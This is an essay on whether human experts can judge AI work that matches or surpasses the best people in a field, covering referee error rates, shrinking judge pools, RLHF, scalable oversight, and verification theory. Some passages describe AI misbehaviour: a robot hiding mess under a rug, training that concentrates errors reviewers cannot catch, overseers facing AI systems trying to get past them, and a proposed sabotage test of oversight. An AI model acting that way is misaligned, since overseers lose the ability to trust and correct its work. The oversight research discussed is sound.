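# Who can judge AI work at the top of a field? The shrinking pool of qualified experts

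## What it means to be qualified to judge

In expert judgment of AI work, people who know a field well assess what AI systems produce in it, such as proofs, programs, medical advice and plans for experiments. For most of the history of AI, this was the easy part, because the systems did worse than the experts, who could see the mistakes. It gets hard once the work matches or surpasses what the best people in the field can do, because flawed work at that level may look sound to nearly everybody. On one view, the number of people who can tell the difference falls from thousands to dozens and then to nobody. On another, checking work is so much easier than producing it that human judges stay useful far beyond their own ability.

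AI has most clearly reached that level in mathematics. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that have been solved but whose solutions have never been made public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 four systems together produced acceptable solutions to seven of ten problems. On a new set in October, a single system solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to referees' scores reproduced in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the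 moment AI overtook them in mathematics.

AI does less well at other kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In an earlier round, the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) rates Anthropic's newest model as "almost" equal to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and adds that its remaining weaknesses are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This makes judging harder, since judges have mostly relied on simple errors to catch AI's failures.

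### What verdicts are for

People use expert verdicts on AI work in three ways, and a bad verdict does different damage in each.

People's judgments of a model's outputs can be used to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. The raters' mistakes therefore become part of the training target. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces many of these mistakes to ordinary causes, such as haste and waning attention, and warns that different raters can make the same ones. Shared mistakes are worse because averaging over more raters reduces random errors but not common ones. Raters' expertise also matters. Crowds of non-specialists label images well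 enough, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out, but they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate.

Verdicts also supply the answer keys for benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI systems. A key holds the answers that the benchmark's makers believe are correct. One well-known benchmark is GPQA, which *Safetywashing* (2024) describes as a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. Its makers hoped it would help experts learn to get truthful information from systems more capable than themselves. Someone has to check that the key is correct. For First Proof, the mathematicians who contributed problems wrote full solutions, and one other expert refereed each solution before the formal tests of the AI systems began. An error in the key makes a good system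 look worse than it is, because its correct answer is marked wrong.

The oldest use of expert judgment is to decide whether to accept a claim into a field's knowledge. If experts accept a false claim, it damages the later work that relies on it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes acceptance as a series of stages. Someone produces a proof and someone verifies it. The proof then needs a readable explanation, after which other mathematicians digest it and build on it, and eventually it may enter the textbooks in a better form than its author gave it. Tao thinks authors and their tools can encourage the later stages but cannot carry them out alone. An AI proof from 2026 has gone through some of these stages. It settled a prominent open problem, and outside mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked it, simplified it and placed it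 in context (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

### Two ways of being wrong

A qualified judge, here, is a person whose verdict on a given piece of work is right often enough, by a stated standard, for others to rely on it. Judges can err by accepting wrong work or by rejecting correct work, and someone who is good at avoiding one error may be poor at avoiding the other. For example, a referee who rejects everything never accepts wrong work but also rejects all the correct work.

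Suppose a referee accepts 10% of wrong proofs and rejects 20% of right ones. If 190 out of 200 proofs are wrong, the referee accepts 19 wrong proofs and 8 right ones, so most of the accepted proofs are wrong. If 190 are right instead, the referee accepts 152 right proofs and only one wrong one, so an acceptance is strong evidence that a proof is right. But the referee also rejects 47 proofs, and 38 of those are right.

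The referee's error rates are the same for both piles. The first pile resembles the mail that mathematicians have always received from amateurs, and the second is what a very capable AI system would send. As AI work improves, a judge of fixed ability wrongly accepts less of it and wrongly rejects more, so an expert's "no" becomes weaker evidence that the work is bad. This holds only if the two error rates stay the same, and they may not, because a better system's errors are likely to be harder to see.

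Credentials don't establish that someone can judge AI work accurately. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers paid 50 people to compare pairs of research reports written by AI systems. The raters had graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, so most evaluations would count them as experts. Two raters who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When two raters disagree, at most one is right, so their average accuracy was at most 79%, even if they were right every time they agreed. The study used only ten pairs, however, and there may be no firm answer to which of two reports is better.

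The definition also includes the words "by a stated standard" because the verdict on a proof can depend on the standard applied. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two written policies for grading proofs. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, a missing step that takes real thought is a substantial fault even if the final answer is correct. Under the policy for First Proof solutions, the same omission is minor as long as the solution states the needed claim, gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. Two careful referees applying different policies could therefore disagree about the same proof without either making a mistake. The First Proof organizers faced this problem in June, when referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. They answered that a revision is minor if the referee would trust a mathematician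 who knows the area to fix the gap, without checking the fix.

The pool of judges is the number of people qualified to judge a particular piece of work, rather than its field as a whole. There are a great many mathematicians, but Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three qualified graders for each problem, even after asking the problem's authors to suggest names. They added formal refereeing because the project's first round, in February, had none. Some of the AI solutions from that round turned out to be nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the correctness of the company's own attempts is hard to establish without expert review.

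There can be a shortage of volunteers even when there are enough qualified judges. Tao reports that the website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, that no expert has yet vouched for many of them, and that some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to check them. The experts who have not come forward may be qualified but busy.

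### Correct, new, important, understood

"Is this work good?" runs together four questions, and a person can be qualified to answer one of them and hopeless at the rest.

Correctness comes first in most reviews. Abouzaid and colleagues told their referees to give it the most weight, and ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

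Judging whether work is new takes a different sort of knowledge, because the judge has to know what others have already done. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the answers were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős website and its list of open problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found papers that even Bloom did not know about. In First Proof, three systems solved a geometry problem by carrying over the argument of an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Several of the solutions to that problem reused the paper's phrasing and labels without citing it. A referee who did not know the paper could have accepted the mathematics and credited the machine with the idea.

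Whether work matters depends on the field's aims, and people can judge this about their own results with some detachment. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed a First Proof problem in probability, described their key observation as closer to "a nice note" than to a fundamental breakthrough. A system that solves their problem has produced a real result of about that importance.

Whether a judge understands the work depends as much on the judge as on the work, and the gap between understanding a result and knowing it is correct is wider than it used to be. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the organizations behind the software that checked the proof declared "full confidence" in it while mathematicians could not yet read it. Tao would not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level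 talk on it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as "incomplete", even after a computer has verified it. His view concerns the purpose of mathematics rather than the truth of the theorem, and much of the confusion about AI results comes from hearing "nobody understands it" as "nobody knows whether it is right".

### Arbiters and ground truth

An arbiter is whatever settles whether a claim is right, and there are four kinds. A person can read the work and decide. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An experiment can settle a claim about how the world behaves or how fast a program runs. A later outcome can settle a prediction, such as a forecast of where a storm will hit.

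The last three reduce the work of human judges, but less than it may seem, because they mainly help check correctness. When OpenAI released machine-checked solutions to ten open problems in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE noted that someone still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the problem as mathematicians pose it and to judge whether the result mattered.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the judge's opinion, but researchers often use the phrase more loosely. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) treats 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas as ground truth and finds that no AI model's ratings correlated with them above 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models and the scientists disagree about which ideas are good, but the correlation is not evidence of who is right, because the scientists' ratings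 are also opinions and nobody has yet carried out the ideas. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closer to the strict meaning. It builds a test for automatic proof checking from First Proof's referee reports, dropping one error-ridden system and then every solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the original 39. Agreement between independent referees is decent evidence of truth, but this method excludes the hardest cases, which split the experts.

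To measure a judge's two error rates, we have to compare the judge's verdicts with ground truth, which is usually unavailable at the time for work at the frontier of a field. First Proof gets around this by choosing problems that a human has already solved privately. That works for measuring AI systems and their referees up to the level of the contributors. Beyond that level, evidence that a judge is qualified has to come from easier work, from one of the other arbiters, or from waiting.

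### Scalable oversight

AI researchers have studied a version of this problem for a decade under the name "scalable oversight", though the term's meaning has shifted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), it meant getting safe behaviour out of a limited number of human judgments. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The people in the office could correctly judge any doubtful item, but they don't have time to answer such questions all day. The robot's trainers therefore rely on a sign of success that is easier to check, such as "no visible dirt", and a robot that learns from this sign may hide the mess under a rug.

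Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize the limits of human ability. They ask how to supervise systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, where even unlimited human attention might not be enough. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses "scalable oversight" to cover two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some of what AI systems do is too complex for people to evaluate.

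Having too few reviewers for the amount of AI work is a different problem from having none who can understand it, and the two may arise at different times. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues found that more code was arriving in leading open-source AI projects, with fewer human review comments per line. Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume, but not with work that none of them could understand.

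Bowman and colleagues proposed studying the harder problem before it arrived, through experiments on tasks where a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists mark the result only at the end. Researchers can then learn of their mistakes from the specialists instead of from real-world consequences. The experiments require specialists who outperform the model, but the researchers hoped to develop a technique that people could trust on tasks where no such specialists exist.

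## The case that the pool of judges shrinks to nobody

When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, Tao compared working with it to working with "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, recalls the joke that followed: if it already takes one of the brightest people alive to grade a model, nobody will be qualified to grade the models that come later. Written out in full, the joke is an argument with four premises:

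1. Judging a piece of work takes skill close to the skill needed to produce it.
2. In any field, few people have the highest levels of skill.
3. AI output passes those levels and keeps improving.
4. No other arbiter takes the expert's place.

If all four premises are true, the number of qualified judges falls as AI improves and eventually reaches zero. People would still give verdicts on AI work, but nobody would have good reason to rely on them. Those who make the argument usually state one or two of the premises and assume the rest.

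### What supports each premise

The claim that judging work takes nearly as much skill as producing it is most convincing where bad work no longer looks bad. Huyen notes that most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do so at doctoral level. Huyen adds that anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but a person may have to read the book to check a fluent one, and reading the book is most of the work of writing a summary. The essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that people who don't know a field can't reliably hire experts in it, because they can't tell experts from non-experts, and that they can't reliably reward expert thinking in a model for the same reason.

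AI work may be even harder to judge than human work of the same standard, because reviewers have learned to find errors from human mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warn that AI agents are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones. These are all reasons to expect judging to be hard, but they don't measure how hard it is. The direct test is how well referees judge work they could not have produced. Cases in which experts rejected correct results also help test whether experts recognize such work when it is right.

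Few people are at the top of a field, almost by definition, so what matters is how steeply the numbers fall. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give the fullest account. They use "the evaluative 1%" as a label, not a count, for the people who can write test questions hard enough to separate the leading AI models. In their model, a question is informative only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best AI systems can manage. As the systems improve, useful questions get harder, and the cost of writing one rises at an increasing rate because fewer people can do it. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand weaker evaluators could not replace a hundred strong evaluators, because they would mostly produce easy and middling questions.

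Esposito and Zhang's evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Most of these people earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is a sign of mild scarcity. If only a handful of people could do the work, they could charge many times their usual rate. Writing a hard question is also a different job from judging an answer to it. Esposito and Zhang expect demand for top evaluators to last as long as people use benchmarks to measure AI, and they don't conclude that the pool will empty. The cost in their model rises without reaching a point where no human can do the job. The argument that the pool shrinks to nobody adds the claim that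 such a point exists. Mistakes in expert-written answer keys also show how far the number of qualified judges falls short of the number of people with the right credentials.

AI's recent proofs are the best evidence that it has surpassed the top experts in a field. In his introduction to Braverman's guest post *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares a survey about how one of his field's two main conferences should change to suit a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world". Progress elsewhere is less even. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks that can be evaluated, while people keep an advantage in long projects and genuine novelty. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says his field is still "on easy mode" because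 models aren't really superhuman yet. Models are now superhuman at proving theorems, but his remark still fits the everyday research work that Epoch AI tested.

This unevenness is a problem for the argument, because the tasks where AI is most clearly superhuman are often those that least need an expert's judgment. We know that AI has surpassed the best people mainly from tasks where something other than an expert can check the result, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis.

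The remaining claim is that nothing can replace the expert. Huyen lists three possible substitutes: testing whether the output does its job, asking another AI to judge it, and ranking AI systems against each other. Tests work for code, but nobody can write a test for a good essay. Ranking still requires somebody to pick the better of two outputs, and the experts who compared AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* agreed only slightly more often than chance.

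Of all the possible judges, AI systems most need evidence that they can do the job. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* reports that a frontier model agreed with an expert consensus far less than a version with the experts' reasoning built in, and that rewording the instructions did not close the gap. A judge built this way needs experts to learn from, so it offers no obvious help with work beyond any expert's level. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", because the two systems may have the same blind spots.

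Even so, proof checkers, experiments and later outcomes can replace the expert for some work, and studies of them show how much. The claim that nothing replaces the expert looks strongest for conceptual research, since *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is optimistic about evaluating the kinds of alignment research that resemble normal science and more worried about the rest. If AI assistants help weaker judges assess stronger work, then judging takes less skill than the argument supposes. And if people come to understand results they could not judge at first, then judging those results only takes more time.

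### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the argument. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers whose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that we can rate any piece of work on the same scale by the skill needed to produce it. Work at level 3, for example, takes a researcher three standard deviations above average.

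If judging a piece of work takes exactly as much skill as producing it, only people who could have produced it can judge it. But people may be able to judge work above the level they can produce. The table shows the size of the pool if they have no such advantage, if the advantage is fixed at one standard deviation, and if it grows with the level of the work and equals half that level.

| Level of the work | Judges with no advantage | Judges with a fixed advantage of 1 | Judges with an advantage of half the level |
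|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 15,866 | 15,866 |
| 3 | 135 | 2,275 | 6,681 |
| 4 | 3 | 135 | 2,275 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3 | 621 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 135 |

A pool of 0.03 means that only about one field in 35 of this size would have even a single qualified judge.

The fixed advantage moves every number down one row and changes nothing else. The pool shrinks to three people at level 5 instead of level 4. If AI work gained half a standard deviation a year, that would be a delay of two years. The pool would still empty with a larger fixed advantage, but later.

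An advantage that grows with the level of the work keeps more judges in the pool, but in the last column the pool still falls to three at level 8 and to 0.03 at level 10. If the work is at level *w* and the advantage is *a*, a judge needs skill of at least *w* − *a*. For anyone to remain qualified however good AI becomes, *w* − *a* must stay within human reach, so the advantage must eventually grow as fast as the level of the work. The advantage is unlimited when a person can confirm an answer no matter how much skill went into finding it. Both camps can accept that checking is easier than producing. They disagree about whether the advantage is fixed, grows or has no limit, and the answer may differ between kinds of work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set AI overseers against AI systems trying to get past them. Greater general capability helped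 the overseer more on some tasks and its opponent more on others.

The pool also shrinks faster at higher levels. With no advantage, moving from level 2 to level 3 cuts it by a factor of 17, moving to level 4 cuts it by a further factor of 43, and moving to level 5 by a further 110. A field could therefore go from over a hundred judges for one generation of AI work to three for the next, with little warning.

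Training more researchers hardly helps. Increasing their number from 100,000 to a million raises the level at which we should expect just one person capable of producing the work only from about 4.3 to 4.8. But a loss of skill does a lot of harm. If half of the 100,000 researchers left, the number above level 3 would drop from 135 to about 67, but if everyone's skill fell by half a standard deviation, it would drop to 23.

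Catalini and colleagues think AI itself could cause such a loss in two ways. Firms that automate entry-level work stop training the people who would have become the next experts, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Today's experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". There is a little evidence for the loss of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. But Catalini and colleagues also expect practice with AI to help people master skills faster, which would counteract this loss.

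The illustration makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that skill follows a bell curve. Esposito and Zhang instead assume a log-normal distribution, in which the best people are further ahead of the rest. The table still holds for that distribution if each level stands for an equal percentage gain in skill instead of an equal amount. The second, more serious assumption is that skill is a single quantity, when much research draws on several skills.

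### Work that needs two specialties

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 researchers can judge the algebra in a paper and 1% can judge its statistics. Each part then has 1,000 qualified judges. If the two skills are unrelated, only 1% of 1%, or ten people, can judge the whole paper. If the paper also needs a third specialty that is just as rare, the expected number of qualified judges is 0.1.

In reality the skills are related, but it's hard to say whether this makes the overlap larger or smaller than ten. Able people tend to do well at several things, which increases it, but reaching the top of one specialty takes years that can't be spent on another, which reduces it.

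When no single referee can judge a whole paper, editors already give each part to a different one. This works when each error lies within one part, but it can miss errors in how the parts fit together. Suppose a proof takes a theorem from one field and applies it in another, where one of the theorem's conditions fails. A specialist from the first field can confirm the theorem, and a specialist from the second can confirm everything that follows from it, without either noticing that the condition fails.

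AI makes such combinations more likely. Catalini and colleagues expect much of its value to come from connecting ideas across fields that no single person or discipline has the time or memory to link. If so, a growing share of AI work will be of the kind that the fewest people can judge, and there could be nobody qualified to judge a particular result even though each field involved has plenty of experts.

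Judging AI work may also be a specialty that combines several skills. Esposito and Zhang say that writers of hard test questions need deep knowledge of the field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with the ways AI systems fail, and skill in designing evaluations. They point out that highly credentialed professionals often lack some of these. But people can learn how AI systems fail much faster than they can learn a field, so this part of the shortage should be easier to fix.

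### The last few judges

Much of the reliability of expert review comes from reviewers catching each other's mistakes, which is harder in a tiny specialty, where the experts have often trained or worked with one another. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time. If three judges make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they learned the same wrong thing from the same teacher, their vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as one judge's.

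With only one judge, we also can't find out that the figure is 90%. Outsiders have no second verdict to compare, so they can't tell a confident expert from a mistaken one.

Even where there are several experts, a small panel may not be able to tell which work is better. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts scored lung cancer research plans written by AI agents with or without a set of added skills. On average, two experts' scores for the same plan differed by more than the two groups' scores did, and the experts' agreement on overall quality was no better than chance. The study mentions possible reasons, including a poor rating form and plans of similar quality. It recommends more experts, training for the raters and a procedure for resolving disagreements, but this advice is of little use to a field with only three qualified judges.

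A small group is also more likely to share an interest in the outcome. Esposito and Zhang write that most of the organizations behind the leading benchmarks have some tie to the AI systems they test, through employment, funding or access. Bodkin and colleagues have a similar worry about the few independent auditors of AI companies, who mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation and so may not be free to report a failure. A field with thousands of judges can exclude those with a stake and still have enough left.

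### What happens in training

Judges' verdicts also train AI systems, and training turns a judge's occasional oversights into a pattern. In another invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 40 contain errors the judge can see, and 10 contain errors the judge can't see. The judge rewards the 60 answers that look right. If the trained model gives only the kinds of answer that earned a reward, in the same proportions, 83% of its answers are right, but the share with hidden errors has risen from 10% to 17%.

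The model has improved a great deal, but the judge now approves of everything. All the remaining errors are ones that this judge can't detect, so further training with the same judge does nothing to discourage them. It could even make things worse. A right answer and a convincing wrong one get the same reward, so if the wrong one is easier to produce, training may make the model produce it more often. The researchers at UK AISI expect this when AI agents do research. They think optimization will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", meaning output that satisfies whatever people measure but doesn't do what they wanted.

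Developers normally fix a model's faults by finding them, changing the training and checking again. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this stops working when the model is smarter than the people checking it. They can normally read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong, but a smarter model's faults may be too subtle to notice, and developers can't correct them if nobody notices them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* extends this to the whole field, arguing that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and that people won't be able to reliably supervise superhuman models.

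How much harm this does depends on how many errors are hidden, and a developer can estimate that number only while someone more skilled than the ordinary raters is available to check the work. This is a reason to run experiments like those Bowman and colleagues proposed while specialists can still outperform the models.

### Attempts to measure the gap

Several groups have tried to measure the gap between what AI produces and what people can review. Catalini and colleagues include it in an economic model as the "Measurability Gap", the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. Because this gap depends on the cost of checking, it can widen even while there are people capable of checking the work.

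*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers would have to work with when judging 24 systems built to carry out research. It found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% report any method of checking that a result is new. Without this material, even a highly skilled judge may be unable to verify a claim. But the developers could supply it now, so this part of the difficulty has little to do with human ability.

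Bodkin and colleagues measured changes in human code review in open-source AI projects, using data from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for contributions with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the contributions without detectable AI use, the same share as before. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though better code would also attract fewer comments. It doesn't show that the code has become too hard for them.

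Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures for companies that use AI in their own AI research. They define an "oversight gap" as the amount of oversight the research needs minus the amount it gets. To track this gap, a company would record how often AI-produced code and analyses turn out to have defects, how closely people had reviewed that work and how long the defects took to surface. It would also record how much time its researchers spend reviewing AI work and how many researchers it still employs. Chan and colleagues include the headcount partly because fewer researchers means fewer people available to check the work, and because decisions about dangerous capabilities could be left to "a handful of humans".

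A company can count only the defects that somebody finds, and Chan and colleagues caution that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. If nobody were left who could judge the work, the recorded defect rate might well fall even if the work had not improved.

Another of their proposals largely avoids this problem. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment, log everything the system tried, and count how many of the attempts its oversight caught. An attempt that everyone missed would still count as a miss because it would be in the log. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate and warn that a system acting on instructions may not behave as it would in normal use.

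## The case that checking stays easier than producing

Optimists reject the argument's first premise, that judging a piece of work takes nearly as much skill as producing it. One of them is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic and doubts that people could check research it produced. Christiano calls this doubt "probably wrong", because in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this beyond experience. People find it easier to review papers than to write them, often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit, and can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it.

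Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, built a research strategy on the same idea. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he argues that humanity can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a full solution to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) may not be in that fraction. He therefore proposes building AI systems to do alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to come up with one, and he asks what the best of a million machine-made ideas would look like. Nobody could read a million ideas, so something else would have to sort them first.

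Leike adds that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they are in trouble even without AI, because a human who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. Critics have replied that human researchers mostly make honest mistakes, whereas training might push an AI system towards proposals that only look right.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) collects evidence that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. His best figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

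That figure is less impressive than it sounds, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Most of the reviewers also write such papers themselves, so the comparison shows that judging takes less time than writing, but not that it takes less skill. Only the difference in skill would keep people qualified to judge as AI improves. Sports spectators can judge players who are far more skilled than they are, but they have a scoreboard to help them.

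### Certificates and the class NP

The mathematical side of the optimists' case comes from the theory of computation. One way to find two smaller numbers that multiply to give 2,021,027 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first 168 primes fail, and the 169th, 1,009, works. But someone who already has the answer, 1,009 × 2,003, can confirm it with a single multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to check.

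The gap between multiplying and factoring grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² small multiplications, while searching for an *n*-digit factor by trial division can take about 10ⁿ attempts. There are much better methods than trial division, but they don't close the gap, and the security of the internet depends on that. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking them takes a split second.

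Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an efficient method can check. One question in NP is whether a number has a factor between 1 and some limit, where the factor is the certificate. Another is whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution, where the completed grid is the certificate.

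Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer from scratch. So for these questions, checking an answer never has to take much more computation than finding it. Most computer scientists also believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are efficient to check but not to find.

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate, meaning a short proof that can be checked quickly, only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a very large puzzle has no solution. Similarly, it can be easy to show that a program has a bug and very hard to show that it has no bugs.

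Some difficult results come with certificates that almost anyone competent can check. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues factored a 250-digit number that cryptographers had published as a challenge, using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Anyone who can run a line of code can check the result by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the original number.

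The answer to an old puzzle in cryptography would be just as easy to check. The puzzle concerns elliptic curves, equations used in much of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The curves in a US standard adopted in 2000 come from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the English phrases that the agency reportedly used to make the seeds.

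If somebody claims to have found such a phrase, or says that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, anyone can repeat the proposed method and compare its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would have almost no chance of reproducing one by accident. This check takes none of the insight needed to find the answer. Confirming an innocent origin would make a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but it wouldn't prove that the curves are secure.

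### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions may be able to check far more than one who can only read a certificate, which is a fixed text. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power and that the verifier has no reason to trust. The verifier makes random choices that the prover can't predict. The prover must be able to convince the verifier if the claim is true, but almost always fail if it is false, whatever it tries.

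Suppose the prover claims to know the total of the formula 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10. The verifier could easily add up four values, but with 100 variables there would be more than 10³⁰ of them. The verifier can instead deal with one variable at a time:

1. The prover claims that the total is 10. The verifier asks for the formula that remains after adding up over *y* and leaving *x* open, and an honest prover sends 4*x* + 3.
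2. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5, for which the prover's formula gives 23. The prover must now show that the original formula, with *x* set to 5, adds up to 23 over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
4. The prover sends that formula, 13*y* + 5. The verifier confirms that 5 and 18 add up to 23, picks a random value for *y*, say 2, and gets 31.
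5. The verifier works out the original formula once, at *x* = 5 and *y* = 2, and also gets 31.

A prover who claims that the total is 12 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4*x* + 4, because the true one adds up to 10. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* from a million values, the false formula matches the true one there at most one time in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend a new false claim with one fewer variable, and the verifier catches it in the last step. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 such rounds instead of 10³⁰ additions.

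Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this technique, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient verifier can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games on very large boards. The winning strategy for such a game may be far too long to write down, but a prover could convince the verifier that it exists.

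These theorems are the best reason to think that, for some work, the checking advantage has no limit. But they apply only if both sides start from an exact statement of the question, so they don't help with questions nobody can state exactly, such as whether a research plan is promising. The verifier must also carry out every step correctly and keep each random choice secret until the prover has answered. The prover may need an astronomical amount of computing, so an AI system much cleverer than any person could know an answer and still be unable to prove it this way.

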